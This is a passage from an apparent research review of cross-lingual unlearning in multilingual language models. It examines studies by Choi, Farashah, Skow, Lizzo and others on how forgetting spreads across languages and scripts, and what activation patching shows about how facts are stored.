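The earliest study of unlearning across languages, *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Choi, Min and Choo, 2024), also worked directly on pretrained models. It used two sizes each of the multilingual model families BLOOM and XGLM, and 32 sentences from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark with the same sentences in over 200 languages. The experiments covered ten of those languages, including English, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili. The study measured memorization accuracy, the percentage of a sentence's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them.

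When they unlearned only the English sentences, BLOOM's memorization accuracy in the other languages hardly dropped. They concluded that unlearning in one language does not automatically transfer to others. Later papers often cite the study for this claim.

For sentences, though, the result is weak evidence about how a model stores facts, because a sentence and its French translation are different sequences of words. Choi and colleagues give the example of *The Little Prince*, which a model may have memorized in several languages. A model that can recite the English edition can't recite the published French one from the same record, because the English text doesn't determine the exact French wording. Memorizing verbatim text in several languages therefore nearly requires a separate copy for each, even in a model that stores every fact only once.

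It is also doubtful that the models had memorized the sentences. The table compares English memorization accuracy on the 32 forget sentences with accuracy on 1,012 test sentences from the same benchmark, before and after removal with LingTea, the method the study introduced.

| Model | Forget sentences, before | Test sentences, before | Forget sentences, after | Test sentences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
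| XGLM-564M | 34.6 | 35.4 | 19.3 | 30.8 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 36.8 | 38.5 | 19.9 | 35.2 |
| BLOOM-560M | 28.4 | 29.5 | 18.2 | 28.5 |
| BLOOM-3B | 35.8 | 36.6 | 17.8 | 35.5 |

All four models predicted the forget sentences slightly worse than the test sentences, whereas a model that had memorized the forget sentences should have predicted them better. In the other languages, the averages for the two sets never differed by more than 1.4 points. A model can guess about a third of the tokens in an ordinary English sentence it hasn't seen, and these scores seem to have measured only that ability.

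The models therefore had no special memory of the 32 sentences for the removal to erase. It trained them to predict ordinary sentences badly, and their accuracy on those sentences ended up far below their accuracy on comparable text. Residual access would be meaningless here, since the gap between a model that knew the sentences and one that didn't was about zero to begin with. The English-only test shows that making some English word sequences less probable doesn't make their translations less probable, which any of the accounts of storage would predict.

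### How LingTea works

LingTea removes text in all the chosen languages in a single run. At each step it picks a language at random and alternates between raising the loss on forget examples and protecting the retain examples in that language. Its objective is

$$L = L_f + \lambda\big[\kappa\,L_{\text{LT}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{LM}}\big].$$

The term $L_f$ is gradient ascent on the forget set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the protection. $L_{\text{LT}}$ penalises the model for departing from the predictions of a teacher, a frozen copy of the original model. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the actual text. The weight $\kappa$ is the teacher's confidence, the average probability it gives to the tokens of the retain example.

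If the teacher, which is the original model, gives the tokens of an English example an average probability of 0.8, the model being trained learns mostly by imitating the teacher. If the average for a Telugu example is 0.2, it learns mostly from the Telugu text itself, because imitating a teacher that is weak in Telugu would preserve the teacher's mistakes.

Choi and colleagues compared the adaptive weight with several fixed values of $\kappa$ on BLOOM-3B, and the adaptive weight gave the lowest accuracy on the forget sentences. However, English accuracy fell only to 17.8 when they mixed languages, compared with 13.8 when they removed the sentences one language at a time. Using up to four times as many sentences did not reduce accuracy further.

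### Thirty-two facts

A second experiment in the study bears more directly on where models store knowledge, because it used real facts. The facts came from BMLAMA-53, which contains parallel translations of fill-in-the-blank statements such as "Paris is the capital of ___". Choi and colleagues chose 32 facts for the model to forget in nine languages and measured how often it ranked the right answer first. The table gives the percentages for the largest BLOOM and the smallest XGLM.

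| Model and languages | Forget facts, before | After gradient ascent with retain training | After LingTea | Other facts, before | Other facts, after LingTea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-3B, English | 50.0 | 16.7 | 19.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| BLOOM-3B, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Vietnamese | 24.4 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BLOOM-3B, Catalan, Hindi, Bengali | 14.6 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 16.1 | 18.3 |
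| XGLM-564M, English | 28.1 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| XGLM-564M, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Vietnamese | 13.8 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 17.0 | 17.3 |
| XGLM-564M, Catalan, Hindi, Bengali | 18.8 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 16.9 |

These percentages are based on only 32 facts. BLOOM-3B could recall 16 of them in English before removal and about six afterwards. In Catalan, Hindi and Bengali it could recall fewer than five on average before removal, so most of the "forgetting" in those languages concerned facts the model already couldn't recall.

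XGLM-564M gave the oddest result, losing more than half of its correct answers in the language group that includes French and Arabic but only one of nine in English. If the model stored each fact once for all languages, a removal that destroyed the French answers should have damaged the English ones too. But the difference could equally come from the training, which chose languages at random and used English in only about one step in nine. Choi and colleagues suggest sampling some languages more often. A loss of two or three facts per language is also too small to support a strong conclusion.

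The factual experiment can't confirm the study's main claim either. LingTea and the methods it was compared with removed the facts in all nine languages together, whereas the English-only result measures how well the model predicts sentences. It is still unknown whether unlearning "Paris is the capital of France" in English would have left the French version intact in BLOOM.

### Stereotypes and the answer "Unknown"

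After the experiment on invented authors, Farashah and colleagues ran a second one on Aya-Expanse, this time removing stereotypes about nationalities that the model had learned in pretraining. Here the effect of removal spread widely. They turned SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes covering 178 countries, into multiple-choice questions in the same ten languages. In one question, the model is given "I know a person who is 'wealthy'" and asked who the person is. The options are South Korean, which is the stereotype, three other nationalities or territories, and "Unknown".

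The training penalised the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown". After the researchers applied it in English, the model chose the stereotyped answer less often in all ten languages. NPO gave a similar result. Training in other languages also often reduced biased answers in the remaining languages, by varying amounts. By contrast, unlearning facts about invented authors affected the language used for removal far more than the others. Farashah and colleagues attribute the spread of the bias reduction to representations that the languages share.

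The model may hold a single association between South Koreans and wealth, which English training weakened for every language. Or it may have learned to choose "Unknown" whenever that is an option in a question of this form. The form is the same in every language, so a habit learned in English could carry over to Japanese or Hindi without changing the association.

The researchers' account of their method suggests that the model learned a habit of giving neutral answers. They added a term that kept the model's predictions close to the original on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions, because without it the model tended to give neutral answers even to unrelated queries. The training evidently taught something broader than a change in beliefs about South Koreans. The extra term limits how far the habit spreads to general questions, but it doesn't stop the model from applying the habit to any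 multiple-choice question about a person's nationality.

"Unknown" is also the right answer to these questions, since wealth is not reliable evidence of where someone comes from. A model can learn to answer "unknown" and still associate South Koreans with wealth, as many people do. This may be good enough for a developer who wants less biased answers, but it has the same weakness as unlearning by refusal when used as evidence about where the model stores knowledge.

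Two further tests would help separate the explanations. Researchers could keep the format but ask a question with a definite answer, such as the nationality of a person who holds only a South Korean passport. If the model still chose "Unknown", it would have learned a habit of choosing that option. They could also remove the "Unknown" option and see whether the model returned to the stereotype. If it did so in every language, the model would still have the association.

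Neutral answers rose sharply in Japanese in nearly every run, whichever language the researchers trained in, but the model's perplexity on ordinary Japanese text also rose significantly. Some of the apparent reduction in bias may therefore reflect damage to the model's Japanese. Farashah and colleagues also acknowledge that the original model showed different amounts of bias in different languages, which makes it hard to compare how far the effect spread.

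### Chemistry questions in seven languages

Safety researchers care most about hazardous knowledge, but no published study seems to have tested unlearning with translated WMDP questions. The closest substitute is *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026), which tried to remove knowledge of high-school chemistry. Its questions come from MMMLU, a translated version of a standard multiple-choice exam, with history and law questions as the retain set. The study applied RMU, which scrambles hidden states, to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in English, Spanish and Portuguese, then tested the model in those languages and in German, French, Hindi and Italian.

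They ran it once at layer 2, near the start of the network, and once at layer 30, near the end. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the languages in each row.

| Languages tested | Chemistry, before | Chemistry, after layer 2 | Chemistry, after layer 30 | History and law, before | History and law, after layer 2 | History and law, after layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 2 | 86 | 84 | 63 | 84 |
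| Spanish, Portuguese | 74 | 1 | 73 | 62 | 40 | 62 |
| German, French, Hindi, Italian | 73 | 1 | 72 | 52 | 3 | 52 |

After removal at layer 2, the model scored 1 or 2 per cent on chemistry questions in seven languages. Each question has four options, so a model that had only lost its chemistry would still get about a quarter right by guessing. The lower scores mean that it was avoiding the right answer or no longer giving a usable one. In the four languages left out of the removal, accuracy on history and law collapsed too, so the chemistry scores there don't show whether forgetting spread. The loss was selective only in the three languages used for the removal, and even there the model lost 21 to 23 points on history and law.

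Li and colleagues then restricted the updates to a single layer in the middle of the network, where the languages' hidden states are most alike. They report that removing the target knowledge in three languages erased nearly all of it in up to 12, with general ability largely intact. The same result for hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining would be good evidence that the languages share a record of it. But their model had been fine-tuned before the removal, and if that training included the exam questions, some of what the model lost was learned from those questions and was not chemistry from pretraining.

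### Tracing facts back to documents

None of these removal experiments establishes which languages the model learned the facts from. Another approach is to search the pretraining data for the facts. Zhao and colleagues took the statements that multilingual BERT completed correctly in mLAMA, a fill-in-the-blank set in 53 languages. For each statement, they checked whether the subject and object appeared together in a passage of up to 512 tokens from Wikipedia in the same language.

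Combining this search with the neuron patterns gave three types of fact:

- An *independent* fact activates different neurons in different languages.
- A *shared* fact activates similar neurons, and the text of each language contains it.
- A *transferred* fact activates similar neurons too, but one language's text doesn't contain it, so the model presumably learned it from another.

On average, two languages had an overlap of 0.24 between their 50 most active neurons for a fact, where 1 means identical sets. This is about 19 shared neurons out of 50. English and Chinese had an overlap of 0.21, but they had similar patterns for some facts, often ones with a shared word such as "Google".

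Many facts that looked transferred were easy to guess. In "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega", the subject's name contains the answer, and in "The native language of Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean", the person's name suggests it. Zhao and colleagues set both kinds aside and treated the remainder, such as the network on which *Crime & Punishment* first aired, as probable transfer. Only a fraction of the absent facts remained, including some in languages such as Albanian, Slovenian and Galician. They concluded that transfer occurred but was limited. Even in English, the model completed only 19 per cent of the statements correctly, so the study covers the minority of facts that an early model knew.

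### Following facts through pretraining

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a more recent model, OLMo-7B. The model is mostly English, and its developers published both its training corpus and copies of the model saved during pretraining. The researchers tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on each saved copy, up to about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, and counted how many documents in the corpus mentioned both the subject and the object of each fact.

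English recall reached about 80 per cent after 209 billion tokens, roughly an eighth of the way through pretraining, and barely improved afterwards. By the end, the logarithm of a fact's document count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it, across all languages. For each language, the researchers then found the document count that best separated facts the model knew from facts it didn't. The last two columns give the facts below that count that the model still answered correctly.

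| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Accuracy of the rule | Correct despite a low count | Share of all 1,197 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 0.82 | 7 | 1% |
| Spanish | 12 | 0.60 | 169 | 14% |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 0.83 | 209 | 17% |
| Chinese | 502 | 0.75 | 296 | 25% |
| Russian | 370 | 0.72 | 330 | 28% |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 0.63 | 384 | 32% |

In Arabic, Chinese and Russian, practically all of the rule's mistakes are these surprising successes. Russian has 330 of them, or 28 per cent of the facts, which is also the rule's error rate. The model therefore nearly always recalled facts with a high count in the language, but it also recalled many with a low count.

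Liu and colleagues attribute most of the surprising successes to transfer from English, where the same facts were common, but the evidence is indirect. The successes cluster in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. These facts may be easy to transfer, as the researchers argue, but they are also easy to guess. The model's internal representations provide some further support, since the rare facts it got right lay closer to their English versions than those it got wrong. That could still be because the questions were easier, not because the knowledge came from English. Liu and colleagues note that finding the conditions for transfer would take controlled changes to the pretraining corpus.

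### Taking a fact out of one language's text

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* includes an experiment that varies a model's Persian training data. The researchers started with a model with 572 million parameters, pretrained on 187 billion tokens of English and code. They continued its pretraining on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some of the earlier data to preserve its English, and trained a separate model on each of several versions of the Persian corpus. They then tested the models on 500 facts, with five candidate answers for each. The wrong answers were chosen to be similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

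| Persian training text | Correct in Persian, all facts | Facts the model knew in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Sentences naming both subject and object removed | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
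| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

The version with random deletions lost about as much text as the one without the subjects, yet its result matched that of the full corpus. The drop from 59.7 to 39.9 per cent must therefore come from the missing facts, not the smaller corpus.

The model with no Persian training scored 27.5 per cent, partly by chance and partly from cues in the names, so a score of 39.9 per cent doesn't mean that two-fifths of the English facts reached Persian. The full corpus added 32 points to that baseline, and the corpus without the subjects added 12. A little under two-fifths of the improvement therefore came without any Persian sentence about the subject. The researchers call this very limited transfer, which is a fair description if the hope is that English facts will appear in Persian automatically. Still, the result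 means that at least some pretraining facts are not stored as strictly separate copies in each language, although Persian text about the subject supplied most of the gain.

The result also weakens the evidence from tracing. Deleting only the sentences that named both the subject and the object left much more knowledge in place than deleting every mention of the subject, apparently because the model had pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences. Researchers who count a fact as absent from a language's training data because its subject and object never appear together can therefore mistake knowledge the model learned in that language for transfer. Zhao and colleagues searched passages and Liu and colleagues searched whole documents, rather than single sentences, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

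Low transfer might also reflect a failure to recognise names. A model that has never seen "Einstein" in Persian script could know facts about him from English but fail to connect them to the Persian spelling. To test this, the researchers used the neutral sentences to show the model each name in Persian without the facts, but accuracy fell instead of rising. They suggest that the repeated sentences may have given the model a shallow Persian representation of each person that displaced the English one, or that the repetition itself lowered accuracy. If either is right, the test does not rule out the name explanation.

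Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in English. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions stayed near the floor, while those with 100,000 to 10 million reached 46 to 51 per cent. For subjects with one to ten million mentions, the model trained on the full Persian corpus reached 82 per cent, so direct exposure still added about 30 points. Facts about Persian figures and places, which are rare in English text, transferred at 25.0 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent for globally known subjects. The 25.0 per cent figure is fragile because the model knew only about 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts in English, so only about six transferred.

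## How related languages, shared scripts and data volume affect the result

If a model stores a fully separate copy of a fact for each language, forgetting it in one language should not spread to the others. If it stores a single shared record, forgetting should spread equally to all of them. If storage is partly shared, forgetting should spread more between languages that have more in common.

A graded pattern doesn't prove partial sharing, though, because suppression can be graded too. For example, a block tied to an author's name would work in some languages but not others.

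### Language family and script

Xiang and colleagues chose their five languages to separate the effects of language family and script. Comparing Russian with Chinese isolates the effect of sharing a family with English, and comparing Turkish with Chinese isolates the effect of sharing a script with English.

The table groups all 20 pairings of a teaching language with a different removal language by what the two languages share. For each group, it gives the average number of points that Qwen2.5-7B lost in the teaching language. Starting scores ranged from 82 to 99.

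| What the two languages share | Languages | Average loss | Average loss, leaving out removal in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and script | English and German | 29 | 17 |
| Script only | Turkish with English or German | 27 | 18 |
| Family only | Russian with English or German | 11 | 11 |
| Neither | Chinese with any other, Turkish with Russian | 4 | 5 |

The losses vary in degree, as partial sharing predicts, and script seems to matter more than family. Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads most when two languages share both. But after removal in English, the Turkish-taught model lost 55 points and the German-taught model only 41, so sharing a family as well as a script did not increase forgetting in that comparison.

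With only five languages, each category depends on one or two of them. "Script only" always involves Turkish, and the Turkish-taught model was generally easy to disturb. It lost 16 or 17 points even after removal in Russian or Chinese, which share neither family nor script with Turkish.

Script also seems to matter in the jointly taught models of Skow and colleagues. After removal in three of six languages, models taught in a set of Latin-script languages kept 25 to 35 per cent of their access in the other three, compared with 40 to 54 per cent in the two sets that mixed scripts. The Latin-script languages come from five families, so family can't explain the difference. The sets also differed in other ways, such as how much training text their languages have.

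A shared script could also spread forgetting through the author's name alone, even if the languages don't share a stored record of the facts. Researchers could test this by asking the Turkish questions with the author's name in Cyrillic letters. If the model could then recall the facts, much of the forgetting depended on the name's Latin spelling.

### Grammar and sounds

Farashah and colleagues compared forgetting with three measures of the distance between languages, taken from URIEL, a database of language features. Syntactic distance covers grammar, such as word order. Phonological distance covers sound patterns, and inventory distance covers the set of speech sounds a language uses. The researchers correlated each measure with the share of the answer's probability that remained after removal, across the 90 ordered pairs of their ten languages.

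| Distance | Correlation with surviving probability | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 0.35 to 0.40 | 12 to 16% |
| Inventory | 0.22 to 0.30 | 5 to 9% |
| Phonological | 0.12 to 0.17 | 1 to 3% |

Answers survived better in languages whose grammar differed more from that of the removal language. But even syntactic distance explains only about 15 per cent of the variation, and the correlations with phonological distance could easily be due to chance.

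The evidence for syntactic distance is also weaker than its p-values of 0.0008 or less suggest. The calculation seems to treat the 90 pairs as independent, although each language appears in 18 of them. One language with both unusual grammar and unusual resistance to forgetting could produce much of the correlation. Distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why removal in one language affects another more than the reverse. Farashah and colleagues conclude that structural and lexical properties predict forgetting best, but the inventory measure compares sounds, not vocabulary.

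Japanese and Korean fit the grammatical explanation well. They use different scripts and belong to different families in the researchers' classification, but both put the verb last and mark a noun's role with a particle after it. Of the nine removal languages other than Japanese, Korean lowered the probability of the Japanese answers most under all three methods. With gradient difference, that probability fell to 0.34, compared with 0.56 to 0.74 for the other eight languages.

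Script seems to matter for Arabic and Farsi too, which are unrelated but use nearly the same alphabet. Removal in Farsi affected the Arabic answers more than removal in any other language did, again under all three methods. Removal in Hebrew, which is related to Arabic but has its own script, affected the Arabic answers less.

The result for English and Korean fits neither explanation. The two languages differ in family, script and word order, yet removal in Korean with gradient difference left the English answers at 0.29. This was the largest effect that another language had on English, slightly ahead of French at 0.32. Hindi is related to English but was one of the most isolated languages in the study, and the same kind of removal in Hindi left the English answers at 0.78.

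### The amount of training text

Researchers disagree about whether forgetting spreads mainly from languages with a lot of training text. According to Farashah and colleagues, Lu and Koehn attribute cross-lingual effects mainly to differences in resources. Farashah and colleagues argue that forgetting doesn't necessarily spread mainly through high-resource languages. Xiang and colleagues report that forgetting spreads more from languages with high coverage in pretraining, which they identify as English and Chinese, than from German, Russian and Turkish.

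Xiang and colleagues' results support this for English but not for Chinese. Removal in English lowered the scores of models taught in the other languages by an average of 26.5 points, compared with 13.8 for German, 9.3 for Russian, 8.3 for Chinese and 5.3 for Turkish. They say the effect is strongest where languages also share a script or family, and Chinese shares neither with the other four. Their design therefore can't separate the effect of having plenty of Chinese text from that of Chinese being unlike the other languages.

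The ten languages of Farashah and colleagues are a better test because four of them are among the languages with the most available text. For each language, the table gives the average probability of the correct answers in the other nine after removal in that language. A lower figure means that forgetting spread further.

| Removal language | Text available (5 = most) | Gradient difference | GradDiff-KL | NPO |
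|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| French | 5 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Japanese | 5 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Korean | 4 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Russian | 4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Farsi | 4 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Unlearning in English and French spread forgetting furthest under gradient difference and NPO, but Japanese and Arabic, which are in the same resource class, were among the weakest. Under GradDiff-KL, Indonesian, Russian and Hebrew all spread it further than English. So the amount of text available in a language doesn't predict well how far unlearning in that language spreads. The resource classes describe how much text and data exist in each language, not how much the model's developers used.

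Skow and colleagues' results also suggest that English in particular, rather than high-resource languages in general, works best for removal. In their nine models taught in six languages, they tried each language alone as the removal language. English did best in eight of the nine, but removal in English still left 64 to 77 per cent of the access in the other five languages, compared with an average of 78 to 88 per cent across the six choices. Japanese, also a high-resource language, did worst in all three models that had learned the facts in it. The exception was a version of Tiny Aya, in which Indonesian did best. Indonesian also did unusually well in Farashah and colleagues' experiments on Aya-Expanse, a related model, so the best removal language may depend on the model.

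More training text in a language may also make facts harder to remove from it by unlearning in other languages. When Skow and colleagues taught models the facts in a single language, most of the languages in which the models kept the most access to those facts were low-resource, but Russian and Chinese also ranked near the top for all three removal methods. Nine of the 11 cases in which facts were hardest to remove from Chinese involved Qwen3-4B, which scored higher on the Belebele reading test in Chinese than in any language except English. Of the ten models in which facts were hardest to remove from English with RMU, eight were versions of Llama, which is much better in English than in other languages.

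This suggests that a fact is harder to remove from a language the model handles well, even when it learned the fact in another language. Under the mixed account of storage, this would be because the answering step is stronger in that language. The Llama result is weaker evidence because Llama had enough access in only a few languages for them to be counted, which made English more likely to rank first.

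### One language in two scripts

Two languages differ in more than script, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of script. In a Hindi example that avoids this problem, Skow and colleagues removed facts using questions written in Latin letters but kept the answers in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. The Latin-letter question then no longer produced the answer, but when the same question was in Devanagari, the model still gave the answer a probability of 0.955, down from 0.984.

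Both questions had the same answer, written in the same script, and the removal had trained the model away from it. If the removal had erased the fact or damaged the model's ability to write the answer in Hindi, the model should have failed the Devanagari question too. The removal seems to have left the fact in place but blocked the model from reaching it through questions in Latin letters.

The researchers repeated the test in 16 runs with two model families and two methods, on 318 facts. In half of the runs, they used Devanagari questions for the removal instead. Forgetting was much stronger when the test questions used the same script as the removal questions. The difference in the answer's log-probability was 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU, or factors of about 400 and nearly 4,000. Skow and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress routes tied to the form of a question rather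 than its meaning.

The size of this effect may partly reflect the Latin spelling used. It writes the invented author name Kalkidan Abera as "Kālkidān Aberā", with accents that Hindi speakers rarely type. A model may process such text as unusual input and easily learn to block it separately.

Wording can also matter within a single script. After unlearning in English, the model gave the answer a probability of 0.827 when the question began "Tell me the full name" and 0.621 when it began "What is the full name".

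In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck ran unlearning in English, then tested Hindi and Chinese in both native script and Latin letters. With their own method, UNLEARN, forgetting usually transferred better to the Latin-letter versions. The table gives forget quality, where a score above 0.1 counts as success.

| Model | Hindi, Latin letters | Hindi, native script | Chinese, Latin letters | Chinese, native script |
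|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.174 | 0.040 | – | – |
| Llama 4 | 0.095 | 0.085 | – | – |
| Aya-23 | 0.149 | 0.040 | 0.153 | 0.046 |
| Magistral | – | – | 0.086 | 0.021 |

Lizzo and Heck infer that writing Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters brings them closer to English, and that some parts of a fact's representation remain tied to a script. The results are also consistent with the model storing each fact once and reaching it through shared letters and names. Some of the gap may come from damage to the model, because removal in English lowered Aya-23's utility by 35 per cent in native-script Hindi but by 22 per cent in Hindi written in Latin letters.

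Lizzo and Heck's results for the two forms of Hindi conflict with those of Skow and colleagues. When Lizzo and Heck removed the facts from Aya-23 using Hindi in Latin letters and tested it in native script, forget quality was 0.178, close to the 0.194 from removal in native script. In Llama 3 the two scores were 0.153 and 0.154. By this measure, forgetting transferred almost completely from one script to the other. The Llama 4 results don't help settle the conflict because the paper gives two different figures for the same test, 0.085 and 0.285.

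The removal methods may explain the disagreement. SimNPO and RMU train the model on particular questions and answers, so it can learn to react to the form of the question. UNLEARN removes directions from the weights and may affect whatever the two scripts share. If so, both scripts lead to at least partly the same stored fact, and training on one script mostly blocks access to it from that script. To confirm this, researchers would need to test both kinds of method with the same questions and score.

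### Choosing removal languages with COVER

Skow and colleagues used the uneven spread of forgetting across languages to choose which languages to remove facts in. Removing a fact in every language the model learned it in works best but does more damage. In their nine six-language models, 55 per cent of replies still stated complete facts after removal in English alone. This fell to 20 per cent with removal in the best three languages and 14 per cent with all six, but gibberish replies rose from 3 per cent with English alone to 17 per cent with all six.

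Their selection method, COVER, predicts which few languages will spread forgetting furthest. It uses questions about facts the model should keep, so it doesn't need translations of the facts to be removed. For each pair of languages, it measures how similar the model's hidden states are for a question in one language and its translation in the other. The margin is this similarity minus the question's similarity to the closest question with a different meaning. If the two similarities are 0.90 and 0.86, the margin is 0.04.

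The subtraction matters because hidden states can be very similar even for unrelated questions. COVER averages the margins over layers and questions. For a candidate set of removal languages, it finds the largest margin between each remaining language and any language in the set, then averages these largest margins. The simpler version picks the set with the highest average. The full version also accounts for how weak and uneven the coverage is, using weights learned from 180 earlier removal results.

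Skow and colleagues tested COVER on two new sets of TOFU authors in models taught in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. COVER left 7.8 to 27.3 per cent less residual access in the languages not used for removal than the average of all 20 possible sets of three languages. The table gives the same results in percentage points, next to the gain from using the set that had worked best in four trial runs on the same authors.

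| Model and authors | Access left, average of all sets | Reduction with COVER | Reduction with the best set from trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39.2 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| Tiny Aya, B | 36.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, A | 49.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, B | 47.1 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, A | 48.7 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, B | 49.9 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

For Tiny Aya and Qwen3-4B, COVER did about as well as running the removals and picking the best set. Its simpler version chose the same languages using only the margins. Those margins came from questions unrelated to the forgotten authors, which suggests that forgetting spreads through general similarities in how a model represents languages. The same sets also tended to do well or badly for different authors, with the rankings of the 20 sets correlating at 0.67 to 0.95 between separate groups of authors.

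This is better evidence for partial sharing than the correlations with grammar, because the margins come from the model itself. But the margins measure how similarly the model represents the questions, and two languages could have similar question representations without sharing the stored answer. The method's success is therefore as consistent with a single record reached by several paths as with overlapping records.

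Part of the gain also comes from the languages COVER leaves out of the test. Skow and colleagues score a set only on the languages it doesn't contain, so adding a language that resists forgetting removes it from the score. For Qwen3-4B, English, Spanish and Chinese were the three strongest removal languages when used alone. Used together in one training run, they were the worst of the 20 sets and left 55 per cent of the access in Arabic, Japanese and Russian. Arabic, Japanese and Spanish were the best set and left 26 per cent in the other three languages, although Japanese had been the weakest language alone. A developer benefits from unlearning directly in the languages that resist forgetting, but the improvement doesn't mean that forgetting spread further from Japanese.

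COVER worked less well on text other than TOFU's short questions. On a set of stories and biographies, the full version cut residual access in Qwen3-4B by 21.3 per cent and chose the best of the 20 sets in both runs, but the margins alone cut it by only 3.9 per cent. On 100 news documents with human translations in eight languages, COVER cut residual access by 6.1 per cent in Tiny Aya and 2.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B when the test began at the start of a document. When it began further in, the reductions were 2.0 and 0.9 per cent.

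The smaller gains on news would be expected if languages share facts more than wording, since the test requires a document's exact words, as with the editions of *The Little Prince*. But Skow and colleagues don't report how much the best possible set of languages would have achieved on the news documents, so the choice of languages may have mattered less there.

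## What unlearning changes inside the model

Similar hidden states help predict where forgetting will spread, but they don't show what unlearning changes inside the model. To find out, researchers have compared a model's layers before and after unlearning, edited one layer at a time, and removed the part of the weights that several languages share.

### How a multilingual model recalls a fact

Most of this work assumes that a multilingual network has three stages and that only the early and late layers are tied to a particular language. Xiang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lim, Aji and Cohn which suggests that the middle stage is anchored in the language that dominated pretraining, often English, rather than neutral between languages. This could explain why removal in English spread furthest in Xiang and colleagues' experiments.

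The most detailed evidence about facts comes from *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, in which Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues studied three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes.

1. They gave the model an English sentence, such as "France's capital is", and saved the hidden state of the last token at every layer. The model predicts the next word from this token's final state, so whatever it uses from the sentence has to end up there.
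2. They gave the model a sentence in another language, for example the Spanish for "The capital of the United Kingdom is".
3. At one layer, they replaced the last token's state in the Spanish run with the saved English state, then let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. They recorded the answer and repeated the replacement at each of the other layers.

After the replacement, the model can still draw on the rest of the Spanish sentence, including the name of the country. XGLM and EuroLLM, like most current language models, predict text one token at a time, and in both of them the answer depended on the layer. In terms of this example, the pattern was:

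| Where the English state went in | Answer | What the English state contained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | Londres | No answer yet, and no choice of language |
| Somewhat later | London | The choice of English, but no answer yet |
| Last layers | Paris | The answer to the English question |

"Londres" on its own shows little, because both sentences are about capitals. Fierro and colleagues therefore also paired "France's capital is" with the Spanish for "The official language of France is". When they inserted the English sentence's middle-layer state into the Spanish one, the model often answered "París". The inserted state already encoded the relation "capital", but the answer's language still came from the Spanish sentence. The relation is therefore determined first, then the language, then the answer. In mT5, which has separate networks for reading and writing, the relation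 and the language instead reached the last token at about the same layers.

"London" is the most informative answer about where the model stores knowledge, because the model combined the request from the English state with the country from the Spanish words. The Spanish words must have brought up information about the United Kingdom in a form that an English request could use. Fierro and colleagues therefore treat only the extraction of the answer as specific to each language.

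That conclusion concerns hidden states, not the weights that produced them. A model could have learned the capital separately from English and Spanish text, in different weights, and have both sets of weights write their results in a common format. The English request would then work on the Spanish words just as well. So the experiment is evidence against separate copies that only their own language can use, but not against separate copies in general.

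The researchers also looked for the layers where the model retrieves the information. They added random noise to the subject's tokens so that the model could no longer give the answer, then restored parts of the original run to see which ones brought it back. In EuroLLM and mT5, restoring early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, had a strong effect at the end of the subject's name, and this pattern was highly consistent across languages. XGLM had no such early site. Restoring late feed-forward layers also helped recover the answer in all three models, whereas earlier work on an English model had found that only attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, mattered in the late layers. An unlearning method could therefore stop an answer by changing either the early layers that bring up facts about the subject or the late layers that turn those facts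 into words.

All of this evidence covers only facts that a model could already recall in the language of the question. EuroLLM recalled 2,332 facts in English and 1,790 in Arabic but only 42 in Japanese, so the researchers left Japanese out of that model's analysis. Facts that a model can state in English but not in Japanese would be more informative about where models store knowledge, but the experiment couldn't include them.

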